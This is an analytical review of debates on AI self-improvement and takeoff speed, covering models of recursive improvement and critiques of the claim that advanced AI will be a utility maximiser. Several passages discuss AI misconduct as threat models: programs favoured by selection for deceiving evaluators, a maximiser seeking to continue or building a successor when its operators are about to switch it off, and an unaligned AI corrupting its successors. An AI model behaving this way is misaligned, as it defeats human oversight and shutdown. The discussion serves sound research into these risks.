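Bostrom's formula produces an explosion only if resistance stays low. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, objects that Bostrom never considered resistance that rises with intelligence. For example, a machine of intelligence I might have an optimisation power of 2I + 1 and a resistance of I + 1. Its rate of improvement, power divided by resistance, is 1.5 when I is 1 and 1.9 when I is 9. The rate never reaches 2, so the machine improves steadily without an explosion.

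To find out whether resistance would rise, Benthall looks at prediction, which any machine needs to be good at if it is to improve itself. He models the machine as an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and considers four ways it could predict better:

- It could calculate more accurately. But no calculation is more accurate than a perfect one. Once Alice has worked out that her chance of winning is 2/3, more intelligence won't get her a better answer from the same information.
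- It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start from better prior probabilities. By definition, though, these contain whatever the agent didn't learn from data, so it has no intelligent way to revise them.
- It could get more informative data. This has no obvious ceiling, but the agent has to collect the data from the world, and the cost depends on its surroundings.

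Benthall concludes that a machine can't bring about an intelligence explosion by rewriting its software alone, and that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who can obtain and store data.

The ceilings are real, but we can't tell from them how far below them today's systems are. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut by a factor of 700 the computation needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 language model. That is more than nine halvings, so resistance to improvement was far from infinite.

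The point about prior probabilities is also less restrictive than it sounds. When engineers change a neural network's design, they change what it will conclude from the same data, which is much like giving it a new prior. They try several designs and keep the one that works best, and an AI designing its successor could do the same. Benthall could reasonably call this learning from data, but the data come from computer experiments and are often much easier to get than observations of the outside world.

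### Why growth might slow

Thorstad is willing to assume that AI will reach roughly human-level general intelligence, but he doubts that its growth would then accelerate for long enough to leave people far behind, because rapid growth often stops. The human population is a good example. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) lists its successive doublings from about 200 million in the year 0, which took 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. In 1960, a famous model of this acceleration predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026. In 2019, the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

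Thorstad gives several reasons to expect the same of AI. The easiest discoveries come first, so research becomes less productive. American regulators approved more than 40 drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Bottlenecks also limit progress, since a process can become at most ten times faster if a tenth of it can't be sped up. Hardware faces physical limits, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance.

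He also rejects the historical claim behind Bostrom's assumption of falling resistance. Bostrom supposed that capacity had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort, as Moore's law might suggest, but sustaining Moore's law from 1971 to 2014 took an eighteenfold increase in research effort. Moore's law also describes transistor counts, not intelligence. If intelligence had grown at the same rate, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022.

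The philosopher David Chalmers offered a different reason to expect an intelligence explosion. He suggested that the gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, but made the difference between inventing the computer and inventing nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at designing machines, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing machines.

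Thorstad's evidence about performance partly depends on the choice of units. On the Elo scale used for chess, every 400 extra points multiplies the odds in a player's favour by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a measure of intelligence that shows consistent exponential growth. One candidate is now an AI's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate. Cunningham and colleagues consider this measure flawed.

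His point about falling research productivity is stronger, because even a slow decline adds up over many rounds of improvement. But he accepts that the decline may not matter much for a few steps beyond current knowledge. His point also doesn't settle whether progress will slow, because AI that does research can add to the number of researchers.

### Doublings that get shorter or longer

In economists' models of rapid self-improvement, ideas get harder to find, which slows progress, but the research workforce grows as AI improves, which speeds it up. Davidson and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought summarise the balance between these effects with one number, r, which is how many times software doubles in quality when the total research that has ever gone into it doubles. Their definition of software covers everything about an AI except its computing hardware, including training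 methods and artificially generated data.

To double software once, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The next doubling requires the same proportional increase from a larger base, so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last one. But if AI does all the research, and does it in proportion to its own level, the research also goes twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

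2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. Here is what follows if the first doubling takes six months:

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Time until the model diverges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 511 years | Never |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years | Never |
| 1 | 1.00 | 5 years | Never |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 26 months | 29 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 20 months | Just over 20 months |

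Suppose the first doubling takes 6 months. With r = 1.5, the next ones take 4.8, 3.8, 3.0 months and so on, and the lengths of infinitely many doublings add up to 6/(1 − 0.794), or about 29 months. With r = 0.7, the second doubling takes about 8 months and the third about 11, so progress slows. AI is improving itself in both cases, so a feedback loop alone is not enough for an explosion.

The table also shows that progress can accelerate without amounting to a fast takeoff. With r = 1.5, the first ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times better, take more than two years. The model eventually produces a further thousandfold gain in about eight days, but only after software has already become a million times better.

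Bostrom's example is more extreme than any row of the table. In it, a constant research effort doubles intelligence every 18 months, so each doubling takes the same amount of research as the last. No finite value of r is high enough to produce that.

The model is highly simplified. It assumes that AI does all the research, that the supply of computing power is fixed, and that neither limited computing power nor waiting for experiments slows research. It also keeps r constant, although Davidson and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 eventually, as software approaches physical limits. If so, the acceleration would be the early part of an S-shaped curve.

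It is also unclear what a doubling means for intelligence. Many of these models measure efficiency, so a thousandfold gain might mean a thousand times as many copies of an AI, none of them more intelligent than before. Ord calls this a "labour explosion". He thinks it may be a lower bound, since the copies could also work on making AI more intelligent. But the equations measure efficiency, so they don't yet describe the intelligence explosion Good had in mind. A thousand times as many competent researchers would be a huge change, but they might still be unable to do something that no competent researcher can do.

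### Estimates of r

Estimates of r come from the history of human research. For efficiency gains, Davidson and colleagues cite values of about 1.4 in training image-recognition systems, 0.8 in computer chess, 1.1 in linear programming (a standard method of optimisation) and 3.5 in problem-solving programs. Davidson and Houlden adjusted for the value of new capabilities and for limited computing power, and estimated 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* reviews the same kind of evidence, and Davidson and colleagues give its range as 0.5 to 2.

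Ten doublings of software take 20 months at one end of the table's range and five centuries at the other. Davidson and colleagues think there is about a 50 per cent chance that improvements in software alone would accelerate, which seems a fair reflection of how uncertain the estimates are.

They are more confident about hardware. The clearest example is Moore's law, which Thorstad uses to argue against an explosion. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times from 1971 to 2014, or roughly once every two years. Research effort grew eighteenfold, or just over four doublings, which gives an r of about 5. Chip research became much less productive per researcher, as Thorstad argues, but r was still far above 1. Falling productivity rules out Bostrom's hyperbola but not a slower kind of acceleration.

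Davidson and colleagues also start from about 5 for chip technology. They reduce it to 3 because thinking is only part of the work, double it to 6 because better chips also allow more capable AI, and then reduce it to 4 because the easiest gains have already been made. They estimate a chance of about 65 per cent that better chip designs alone would sustain acceleration, about 80 per cent for robots that build chip factories, and about 90 per cent for all three loops together. None of these figures accounts for regulation or other deliberate delays.

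The factors in this chain of adjustments are mostly judgements, and Davidson and Houlden call *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* a rough research note. One commenter worried that readers would mistake its formal presentation for evidence that the estimates meaningfully constrain the forecast. The worry is reasonable because, although the arithmetic that leads from r to a date is exact, r comes from periods when people did nearly all the research, and the forecast is about a period when they would do almost none. Chip factories also take a long time to build, so a loop that includes them could accelerate for many years without producing a takeoff in days or weeks.

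### Whether computing power holds research back

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If AI provided a hundred times as much thinking but no extra chips, the speed-up in research would depend on how easily thinking can replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, more thinking can largely make up for missing computing power. When it is below 1, the two are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can do.

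If the two inputs have equal weight and thinking increases a hundredfold while computing power stays the same, effective research increases about 30-fold with σ = 2, 10-fold with σ = 1, and just under twofold with σ = 0.5. With σ = 0.5, it would stay below double however much thinking increased.

With σ = 1, doubling the amount of AI thinking makes research only about 1.4 times as fast, so acceleration requires r to be above 2 instead of 1. With σ = 0.5, research speed soon reaches its ceiling, and acceleration stops however high r is.

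Eth and Davidson reply that this limit can rise. Better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips could run more and more experiments as AI improves. This is a good answer for ideas that researchers can test on a small scale, but it is less convincing for ideas whose benefits only appear in a training run as large as the latest model's. If developers use every gain in efficiency to train a bigger model, the number of such runs they can do stays the same.

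People can be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between AI getting more research out of each chip and AI reducing the share of tasks that only humans can do. The paper leaves out computing bottlenecks, but this distinction is useful for analysing Thorstad's example. If people have to do a tenth of the work, research can't become more than ten times faster, however efficient AI becomes at the rest. If the human share falls to a twentieth, the limit rises to twenty times. An intelligence explosion therefore requires the human share to keep shrinking until it is close to zero.

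Cunningham and colleagues combine these possibilities in one condition. They measure each effect as the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. Progress accelerates by itself if

(effect of existing algorithms on new discoveries) + (effect of AI's capabilities on new discoveries) × (effect of better algorithms on capabilities) > 1

Suppose the first effect is 0.4, the second 0.8 and the third 0.5. The total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, so progress slows unless people add more researchers or chips. If the second effect rises to 1.3, the total becomes 1.05 and progress accelerates. The acceleration may be temporary, because a shortage of human labour, experimental computing power or data can push the total back below 1. In their rough calibration, the feedback has about three fifths of the strength needed for acceleration and is rising.

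### How long each round takes

AI progress can accelerate without the level of AI becoming infinite at a finite date. In the standard equation, the rate of improvement is proportional to A^m, where A is the level of AI and m is a fixed power. If m is above 1, A becomes infinite in finite time. Ord shows that this result depends on the form of the equation. If the rate is instead proportional to A × log(A), A eventually overtakes every exponential curve but is finite at every date.

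Ord also considers the generation time, which is the time between one AI and the better AI it helps to build. He proves that A can't become infinite at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. With r = 1.5 and a six-month first doubling, the twentieth doubling must take just over two days and the thirtieth about five hours. If developers need at least a month to train and deploy a new system, they can't keep to that schedule with one doubling per system. A could double many times with each new system, so growth might still be extremely fast, but A would be finite at every date.

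(Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The usual claim is that the curve fits well for a while, and that AI might improve enormously in that time.)

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, used simulations to study how much intelligence helps when tests take time. An agent faces a pool of hypotheses, tests them one at a time, and can test some of them only after confirming others. With probability g, which stands for its intelligence, it picks the most useful hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks one at random. If a fraction f of the pool is useful, its chance of picking a useful hypothesis is

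g + (1 − g) × f

Luuk compares an ordinary agent, with g = 0.1, to a superintelligent one, with g = 0.9. If half the hypotheses are useful, their chances of choosing a useful one are 0.55 and 0.95, so the superintelligence is only about 1.7 times as fast. If useful hypotheses are very rare, the ratio approaches 0.9/0.1 = 9. In the six simulated settings, the superintelligence finished between 1.8 and 8.9 times as fast as the agent with g = 0.1.

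The time per test made a bigger difference. Even a perfect agent, with g = 1, needed 902 units of time in a setting that represented physical experiments, compared with 9.4 in a digital one. Luuk concludes that a fast takeoff is implausible if it requires new physical technology, but accepts that digital work may be an exception.

Much of this follows from the inputs. Luuk made each physical test take 100 times as long as a digital one, so a gap of roughly 100 is unsurprising. The ceiling of 9 comes from setting the ordinary agent's g to 0.1. Luuk also tried agents with g = 0.0009, which raises the ceiling to 1,000, and the superintelligence was up to 82 times as fast. Nobody knows where human scientists belong on this scale. The simulations also keep each agent's intelligence fixed, so they show what a superintelligence might do once it exists but not how quickly AI could become superintelligent.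 Luuk acknowledges a further limitation, that agents can't invent faster tests.

In the digital setting, Luuk added ten points at which the agent had to wait for authorisation. The ordinary agent then took 1.6 times as long, while the superintelligence took almost five times as long because it had wasted little time to begin with. If AI companies required approval for important steps in their research, this might similarly slow a very fast research process more than a slow one.

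AI research falls between the two settings. A program can test a code change in seconds, but a large training run can take weeks or months.

### What maximising adds

None of these growth equations contains a utility function. They assume that AI does research and that this research produces better AI, but not that the AI has goals. Engineers can run a program that finds faster code, install the code and run the program again. The work could also be spread among many separate AI services, with no single agent improving itself.

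The AI does not have to be broadly capable either. Even one of Naudé's small-world maximisers could speed up part of the loop, and Cunningham and colleagues allow for AI that becomes much better at AI research without becoming much better at other economically valuable work. Such AI could accelerate its own development for a time with little effect on the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues also note the opposite possibility, that AI gets very good at a few kinds of optimisation and then stalls until there is progress on the others.

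Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models self-improvement without attributing intentions to the machines. Each program produces successors with certain probabilities, and people decide how much computing power to give each program, which defines its fitness. Fitness need not rise over time, because a program may produce worse successors, which produce worse ones still. But if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself, fitness converges on the highest level the programs can reach.

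The model also shows how misalignment could arise without a maximiser. If people give more computing power to programs that seem useful, and programs can seem more useful by deceiving them, selection favours deception as well as real ability. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. This would remove the reward for deceiving evaluators, but it can't help with qualities that nobody knows how to test.

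A utility function can provide a motive, such as the drive to self-improvement that Omohundro expected. Benthall calls such a motive necessary for an intelligence explosion, but not sufficient. The machine may not need one, because AI companies already have strong reasons to build better AI. A motive in the machine matters most when people want to stop, because a capable maximiser might look for a way to continue, while a program that finds faster code does nothing once its engineers stop running it.

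The economist Joshua Gans argued in 2018 that a paperclip maximiser also has a reason not to build a more powerful AI to help it. The new AI might pursue some other goal and be too powerful to stop, which is the same problem that people face with the maximiser. If the maximiser foresees this, it may decide against building the new AI.

A maximiser may hesitate to build a successor that might not keep its goal, but how much this protects people depends on the odds. Suppose the maximiser can make 100 paperclips itself, while a successor would make 1,000 if it kept the goal and none if it didn't. If utility is the number of paperclips, the maximiser builds the successor whenever the chance of keeping the goal is above 10 per cent. If the successor could make a million paperclips, a chance of just over 0.01 per cent is enough. The hesitation therefore weakens as the successor gets more powerful,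 unless the maximiser's utility levels off as the number of paperclips grows. If its operators are about to switch it off, the maximiser has nothing to lose and will build the successor at almost any odds.

Gans's argument also doesn't apply to every kind of self-improvement, because a maximiser that makes its own code faster and reasons well enough to keep its goal intact doesn't create a rival.

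An AI without stable goals might not hesitate to build a successor. If a company tells a coding agent to train the next model, an agent with no goal of its own to protect has no reason to care what goals that model will have. A maximiser could be more cautious in this respect, though it would be protecting its own goal and not ours. Ord warns that an unaligned AI involved in self-improvement might deliberately corrupt all the systems that come after it. A maximiser that knew how to give its successors its own goal would have solved the problem that made Gans's machine hesitate.

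## Arguments that advanced AI will not be a utility maximiser

Self-improvement doesn't require a utility function, but most of the theorems about power-seeking and badly specified goals assume one. How far they apply to advanced AI depends on whether it will be a maximiser. The usual argument that it will be, known as the coherence argument, is that others can exploit any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility, so capable agents will come to maximise it. Philosophers have found serious gaps in this argument, and several AI researchers have described kinds of advanced AI that wouldn't maximise anything consistently. Few of these critics think such AI would be safe, and some expect it to improve very quickly.

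### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It will pay 1 coin to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and 30 coins, and meets a trader who knows its preferences.

| Trade | Agent gives | Agent gets | Coins left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and 1 coin | C | 29 |
| 2 | C and 1 coin | B | 28 |
| 3 | B and 1 coin | A | 27 |

The agent now has A again and is 3 coins poorer. After ten rounds it has A and no coins. Philosophers call this a money pump. It doesn't work on an agent with a fixed utility function over A, B and C, because no such function can assign A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A.

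Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out the full argument, which Omohundro and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky inspired. It has three premises:

- For each of the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, there is a series of trades that guarantees a loss to any agent that violates it.
- Advanced AI will not be open to exploitation of this kind.
- Knowing that an AI behaves like a maximiser helps us predict what it will do.

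If the first two premises are true, advanced AI will satisfy all four axioms and so behave as if it maximised expected utility. The third premise makes this conclusion useful, but Bales rejects all three premises.

### Avoiding exploitation without maximising

The first premise fails for the continuity axiom. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would not give up B for a chance of A that carried any risk of C, however small. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of C, a 1 per cent risk or even a 0.001 per cent risk. The agent gets something it wants for its penny, so nobody has guaranteed it a loss, though paying may look foolish. The machine that Benavoli and colleagues propose violates continuity in a similar way, because it puts obeying a shutdown instruction above any amount of success at its task.

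Completeness is more controversial. Suppose an agent can't compare a painting with a violin, but prefers the painting to the same painting with a scratch on it. It might swap the painting for the violin and then the violin for the scratched painting, which leaves it worse off. It could protect itself with a rule against accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that the philosopher Petersen has formalised a rule that makes agents with incomplete preferences immune to money pumps. This matters because Gustafsson's defence of the coherence argument, the most extensive so far, uses completeness to derive the other three axioms. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works if we only want to model how an AI behaves, but Thornley, who asks whether an AI will really decide by maximising, thinks it doesn't.

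The second premise assumes that being exploitable does an agent a lot of harm and is easy to fix. But a money pump works only if somebody knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the goods to trade. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when no director has them. If one director ranks three plans X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X and the third Z, X, Y, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, by two votes to one each time. Boards vote this way even in very competitive markets. People usually take advantage of one another through fraud, threats or better knowledge of the market, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect an agent against any of these.

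The loss may be small as well. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) considers a predictor whose present valuation of some payoff differs from the valuation it expects to have after updating. A series of bets that the predictor considers fair can then guarantee it a loss. The largest sure loss, as a share of its initial wealth, is

D / (1 + D)

where D is the distance between the two sets of probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. If D is 0.2, the loss is about 17 per cent. If D is 0.01, it is about 1 per cent, which gives developers little reason to remove the last traces of incoherence. But if a trader could repeat the trick 100 times, even the second predictor would have only 37 per cent of its wealth left. The pressure to become coherent therefore depends on how often others get the chance to exploit the agent.

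Becoming more coherent also takes effort that an agent could put into something more useful, such as understanding finance better, and perfect coherence takes an impossible amount of computation unless the agent describes the world coarsely. Bales points out that an AI with circular preferences may not want a coherent successor. If the AI prefers C to A and its successor prefers A to C, the successor will pay to swap C for A, which the original AI would see as paying to make things worse.

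An incoherent agent that tries to correct itself may also fail to become coherent. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a conflict in how it treats oranges and pears, and decides to value them equally. Its preferences are still circular, because it prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, but values bananas, oranges and pears equally.

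Bales concludes that competition and training will probably push AI towards behaving like a maximiser, mostly in situations that it often meets or in which somebody is likely to exploit it. This is much weaker than the claim that advanced AI will be a maximiser.

### Whether an approximate description is enough

A defender of the coherence argument can accept all this and reply that advanced AI only needs to approximate a utility maximiser. Nobody expects a real machine to maximise perfectly, and the bounded maximiser is already a model of an imperfect one. We can also be confident that a strong chess program will beat us without knowing which moves it will make.

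However, we can predict the result of the chess game because we know the program is trying to win. If we knew only that it maximised something, we couldn't say whether it would try to win, lose or arrange its pawns in a pattern. The victim of the money pump, like the creature that only twitches, also counts as a maximiser if we say that it valued C most at the first trade, B at the second and A at the third. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) points out that a machine that does nothing satisfies the axioms, and so does one that acts only once, since it makes no second choice that could conflict with the first.

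We can predict how a utility maximiser will behave only if we restrict its utility function. A machine that maximises a company's profit over the next thousand years has good reason to acquire a power station, while one that maximises profit until the end of the quarter has little. Bales suggests looking for restrictions in the way developers train current systems, or assuming that advanced AI will have fairly simple goals. Levine thinks a theory that predicts an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance in AI safety, which implies that nobody has one yet.

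The reply shows that an imperfect maximiser can be dangerous. But the danger comes from the machine's particular goal and how persistently it pursues that goal, and the coherence argument gives no information about either. Bales recommends using expected-utility theory alongside other models.

### Pseudo-agents

Grace uses the term pseudo-agent for a machine that pushes towards goals without being a utility maximiser. She thinks every physical system with goals is a pseudo-agent, because exact maximisation takes too much computation. Her claim is too strong for small problems, since ACAS X maximises expected utility within its own model, but it is reasonable for a machine that has to deal with the world at large.

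Pseudo-agents vary in how thoroughly they pursue a goal. An ordinary thermostat turns the heating on and off, and a cleverer one might also open the windows. A near-maximiser would take every worthwhile opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, which might include paying for research or building a mining empire. Grace's example of a "weak pseudo-agent" is a household robot made of a huge number of rules, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". The rules might reliably keep the house tidy, but the robot wouldn't look for new ways to tidy it, and none of its rules would lead it to redesign itself.

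A pseudo-agent can be misaligned without taking its mistaken goal to extremes. In one of Grace's examples, an AI behaves like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. It plans and makes forecasts, but it doesn't invent nanotechnology to control shoppers' brains, because that isn't part of the behaviour its designers gave it. Businesses might prefer this kind of AI, as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways. If maximisers do expensive damage whenever their goals are slightly wrong, customers have a reason not to buy them.

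This incentive has limits. Some of the damage falls on people other than the customer, so Grace expects the market to produce more goal-directed AI than is good for society. Customers also want to delegate strategy, not just routine work. In 2022 she considered a possible future in which most demand was for systems that transform an input without trying to bring about an outcome, like the GPT models of the time. But the agents of 2026 carry out long projects by themselves, which suggests that demand has moved towards systems that pursue outcomes.

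Grace's doubts about a fast takeoff have little to do with pseudo-agency. She argues that a feedback loop can run at any speed, and that technology has been helping people improve technology for centuries. She also thinks people confuse the abilities of one intelligent being with those of a society. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. This is a good argument against a fast takeoff caused by a single machine slightly cleverer than a person. It is less convincing if a company can run a million copies of that machine, and Grace accepts that the total amount of AI labour matters and that her argument doesn't settle that issue. Overall, she thinks catastrophe from AI is a reasonable concern but not overwhelmingly likely.

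### Many weak constraints

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, criticises a well-known story about an AI that is meant to maximise human pleasure and puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. He thinks the story assumes a particular design, in which the AI stores its knowledge as explicit statements and chooses plans with an explicit utility function. When he wrote, nobody had come close to building a general intelligence that way, and he pointed out that humans are general intelligences of a different kind.

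He calls the alternative "swarm relaxation". The system consists of many simple elements, connected by weak constraints on which elements fit together. The elements keep adjusting until they satisfy as many constraints as they can. No single element contains the goal, and the system's motives come from the same process as its thoughts. Neural networks work more like this than like a list of logical statements.

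A small example shows why this might be safer. Suppose the dopamine drip scores 10 for pleasure and an ordinary good life scores 5. A system that counts only pleasure chooses the drip. Now suppose the system also subtracts 4 if people don't consent, 4 if their objections are ignored, and 3 if they can't go on with their lives. The drip violates all three constraints and the ordinary life violates none, so the drip scores 10 − 11 = −1 and the system chooses the ordinary life. If the designers forget any one constraint, the drip still scores at most 3. But if the system has learned to ignore both consent and objections, the drip scores 7 and the system chooses it.

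Having many constraints therefore protects against a single mistake, but less well against several mistakes with a common cause, such as a bias in the training data. A system like this can also have a utility function, since in some simple networks every adjustment reduces a single number that measures how badly the whole network violates its constraints. Loosemore's real objection is to a utility function short enough for a programmer to write down and get badly wrong.

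He also argues that a superintelligent machine would know that its reasoning can fail, so it couldn't sensibly ignore its programmers if they told it that the drip resulted from a design error. In his view, it would see the contradiction in its own design and rebuild itself as a swarm system, so even a badly designed AI would end up safe.

Loosemore's argument doesn't distinguish mistakes about facts from mistakes about goals. A machine that knows it might be wrong about the world has a reason to listen to its programmers on questions of fact. But if its goal is to produce pleasure, learning that they meant something else doesn't show that the dopamine drip fails to do so. Loosemore quotes Yudkowsky's warning that self-checking code won't helpfully reinterpret our instructions. Someone would have to build the machine to act on what its programmers meant. Loosemore may be right that swarm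 systems are easier to build this way, but he doesn't demonstrate it. His seven billion human examples also include people who know that others object to what they are doing and do it anyway.

His paper makes no argument about the speed of takeoff, but it cites "Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable", a 2012 chapter he wrote with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. So his rejection of maximisers didn't come from thinking that AI would improve slowly.

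### Open-ended intelligence

Goertzel helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence" and once headed research at Yudkowsky's institute. In *Superintelligence*, a review essay with the same title as Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) argues that Bostrom and Yudkowsky mistake the dangers of one design, the reward maximiser, for dangers of AI in general. He prefers David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas's idea of open-ended intelligence, which pursues goals but also revises them, invents new ones and sometimes drops long-held ones.

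Goertzel compares an advanced AI to a growing child, who becomes interested in different things rather than just getting better at achieving a baby's goals. The programmers of OpenCog, his own AI project, give it explicit goals, but he says that these only guide the system. Other processes also affect what it does and can change the goals. The original goals may turn out to be scaffolding that helps the system get started.

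Goertzel, in *Open-Ended Motivations*, contrasts how a maximiser and an open-ended system handle conflicting evidence. Suppose an action has an even chance of producing 10 or −10. A maximiser combines these into an expected utility of 0, the same as for doing nothing. An open-ended system would keep track of both possibilities, look for what separates them, and perhaps redefine the action or what it counts as a reward. The contrast is partly unfair, because a maximiser would also investigate if it could easily do so and could act on what it learned, but it normally has no reason to revise what it counts as a reward.

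If an AI's goals keep changing, the usual argument that it will protect them is much weaker. Goertzel adds an argument from competition. An AI that can build any successor it likes has more designs to choose from than one that only builds successors with its own identity and utility function, so it is more likely to produce a winner. This counts against Omohundro's view that machines will guard their goals, but it is hardly reassuring, because the competition would favour the most powerful AI and the argument gives no reason to expect that AI to care about people.

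Goertzel thinks no open-ended intelligence would act as a paperclip maximiser and cover the universe in paperclips, since that would destroy the intelligence itself. He accepts that such a machine might be possible but would classify it as something like an atom bomb rather than a general intelligence. This classification doesn't affect how destructive the machine would be or how hard it would be to build.

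Goertzel returned to the subject in 2025 with *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, a reply to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. Goertzel agrees that nobody can rule out extinction, but he sees no good reason to think it likely. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares treat intelligence as pure optimisation and ignore the experience and relationships that shape real minds. He says developers will start with something that has absorbed a version of human values and whose purpose is to serve at least some people, rather than pick a mind at random from all possible minds. He also argues that intelligence and values go together in practice, since mammals are both more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles.

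The point about random minds is good, and it also applies to Gallow's work on random desires. The comparison with mammals is less persuasive. Mammals care for their young and many live in groups, which favoured the evolution of compassion, but those pressures don't apply to a machine. Goertzel's own theory also makes good initial values less reassuring. In *Open-Ended Motivations* he says that it will generally be impossible or infeasible to tell in advance what goals such an intelligence will have after it transforms itself. If so, we can't count on it to keep the values its developers gave it.

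Goertzel nevertheless expects rapid progress. In the 2015 essay, he thought human-level AI would transform the world in well under 16 years, and more likely in years than decades. In the 2025 reply, he expected human-level AI around 2029 or a little sooner, though not from larger language models alone, and assumed it could improve itself repeatedly. The transition he expects is still slower than a fast takeoff, which would take days or weeks.

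### Intelligence as a collection of services

Drexler doubts that advanced AI needs to be a single agent of any kind. He describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a task, such as translating a document, designing an engine or testing a program. Because one of these tasks is developing new services, the collection can learn to do almost anything. It can therefore be generally intelligent even though no system within it has a general goal.

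Drexler disputes the objection that a group of rational agents is really one big rational agent. He points out that there is no standard way to add up the utilities of different agents, and that a group of maximisers, such as a board of directors, need not maximise anything. A customer can also ask one service to propose a plan and a rival to criticise it, which isn't possible with a single agent.

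He thinks strong optimisation can make a service safer. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers, because its designers optimised it for speed. Similarly, if developers optimise a translation system for both quality and low resource use, it will use its resources only for translation. This holds only if the task is limited in time and scope and the objective penalises resource use and side effects. Without those conditions, a system such as a recommender sacrifices whatever its objective omits.

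Drexler's example of translation, published three years before Naudé's first paper on the subject, bears on Naudé's claim that narrow maximisers are safe because their worlds are small. A good translation system may need a large model of the world, covering history, psychology and chemistry, but its task is only to receive one text and return another. This limit on its task confines the system, and a designer could keep the limit while letting the system learn about everything.

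In this picture, no single machine with a long-term goal resists control, but other kinds of misalignment remain. Drexler accepts that combinations of services could behave like a dangerous agent, either by design or because competition favours the combinations that do. He also thinks organisations would naturally use the services to pursue money and power. Some services also have harmful objectives of their own. He mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot trained partly to keep people in conversation for as long as possible.

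Drexler expects progress to accelerate as AI takes over the tasks that make up AI research, such as designing networks, improving training methods and building tests. Each task it takes over speeds up the rest, until development proceeds at a pace with "no obvious limits". This does not require any machine to rewrite itself, and Drexler considers a self-modifying agent harder to build and no more useful. People could supervise how organisations apply the technology without slowing basic research. He concludes that extreme risks may be relatively avoidable, but that ordinary ones, such as failures, abuse and economic disruption, may arrive sooner and be more acute than people expect.

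The weak point in Drexler's argument is his claim that there would be little reason to build general agents. Somebody has to decide which services to use, in what order and for what purpose. If a person does this, they limit the speed of the whole system. If a company gives the job to an AI that pursues the company's aims over months, the system acts much like a general agent. Drexler thought people would keep strategic decisions because speed matters less there and the stakes are higher. That is plausible for a government deciding whether to go to war, but less so for the thousands of moderately important decisions a business makes every week.

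### The argument from animals

In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) thinks that useful general AI will have to be an autonomous agent, and that we should expect it to resemble an animal more than a tool. He defines general intelligence as the ability to exploit an environment productively in almost any situation, including very unfamiliar ones, which the agent does on its own behalf. If the agent has a utility function at all, it may be arbitrarily complex and unknown even to the agent.

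Minai's main argument is that the qualities people want in AI conflict. They want it to be obedient, honest, transparent and reliable, but also autonomous, creative, flexible and able to keep learning. A robot waiter or nursing-home attendant would need all of the latter qualities because it would constantly meet situations that nobody had planned for. But an agent that can make its own plans can also deceive and disobey, and one that never stops learning may lose the values it started with. Minai therefore concludes that perfect alignment is impossible for any agent worth having.

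He proposes aiming for "bounded alignment", which means behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. We expect no more from well-behaved people and trained animals. To achieve this, he says, developers should teach values in stages from the beginning, as parents do, instead of adding them after most of the training is over.

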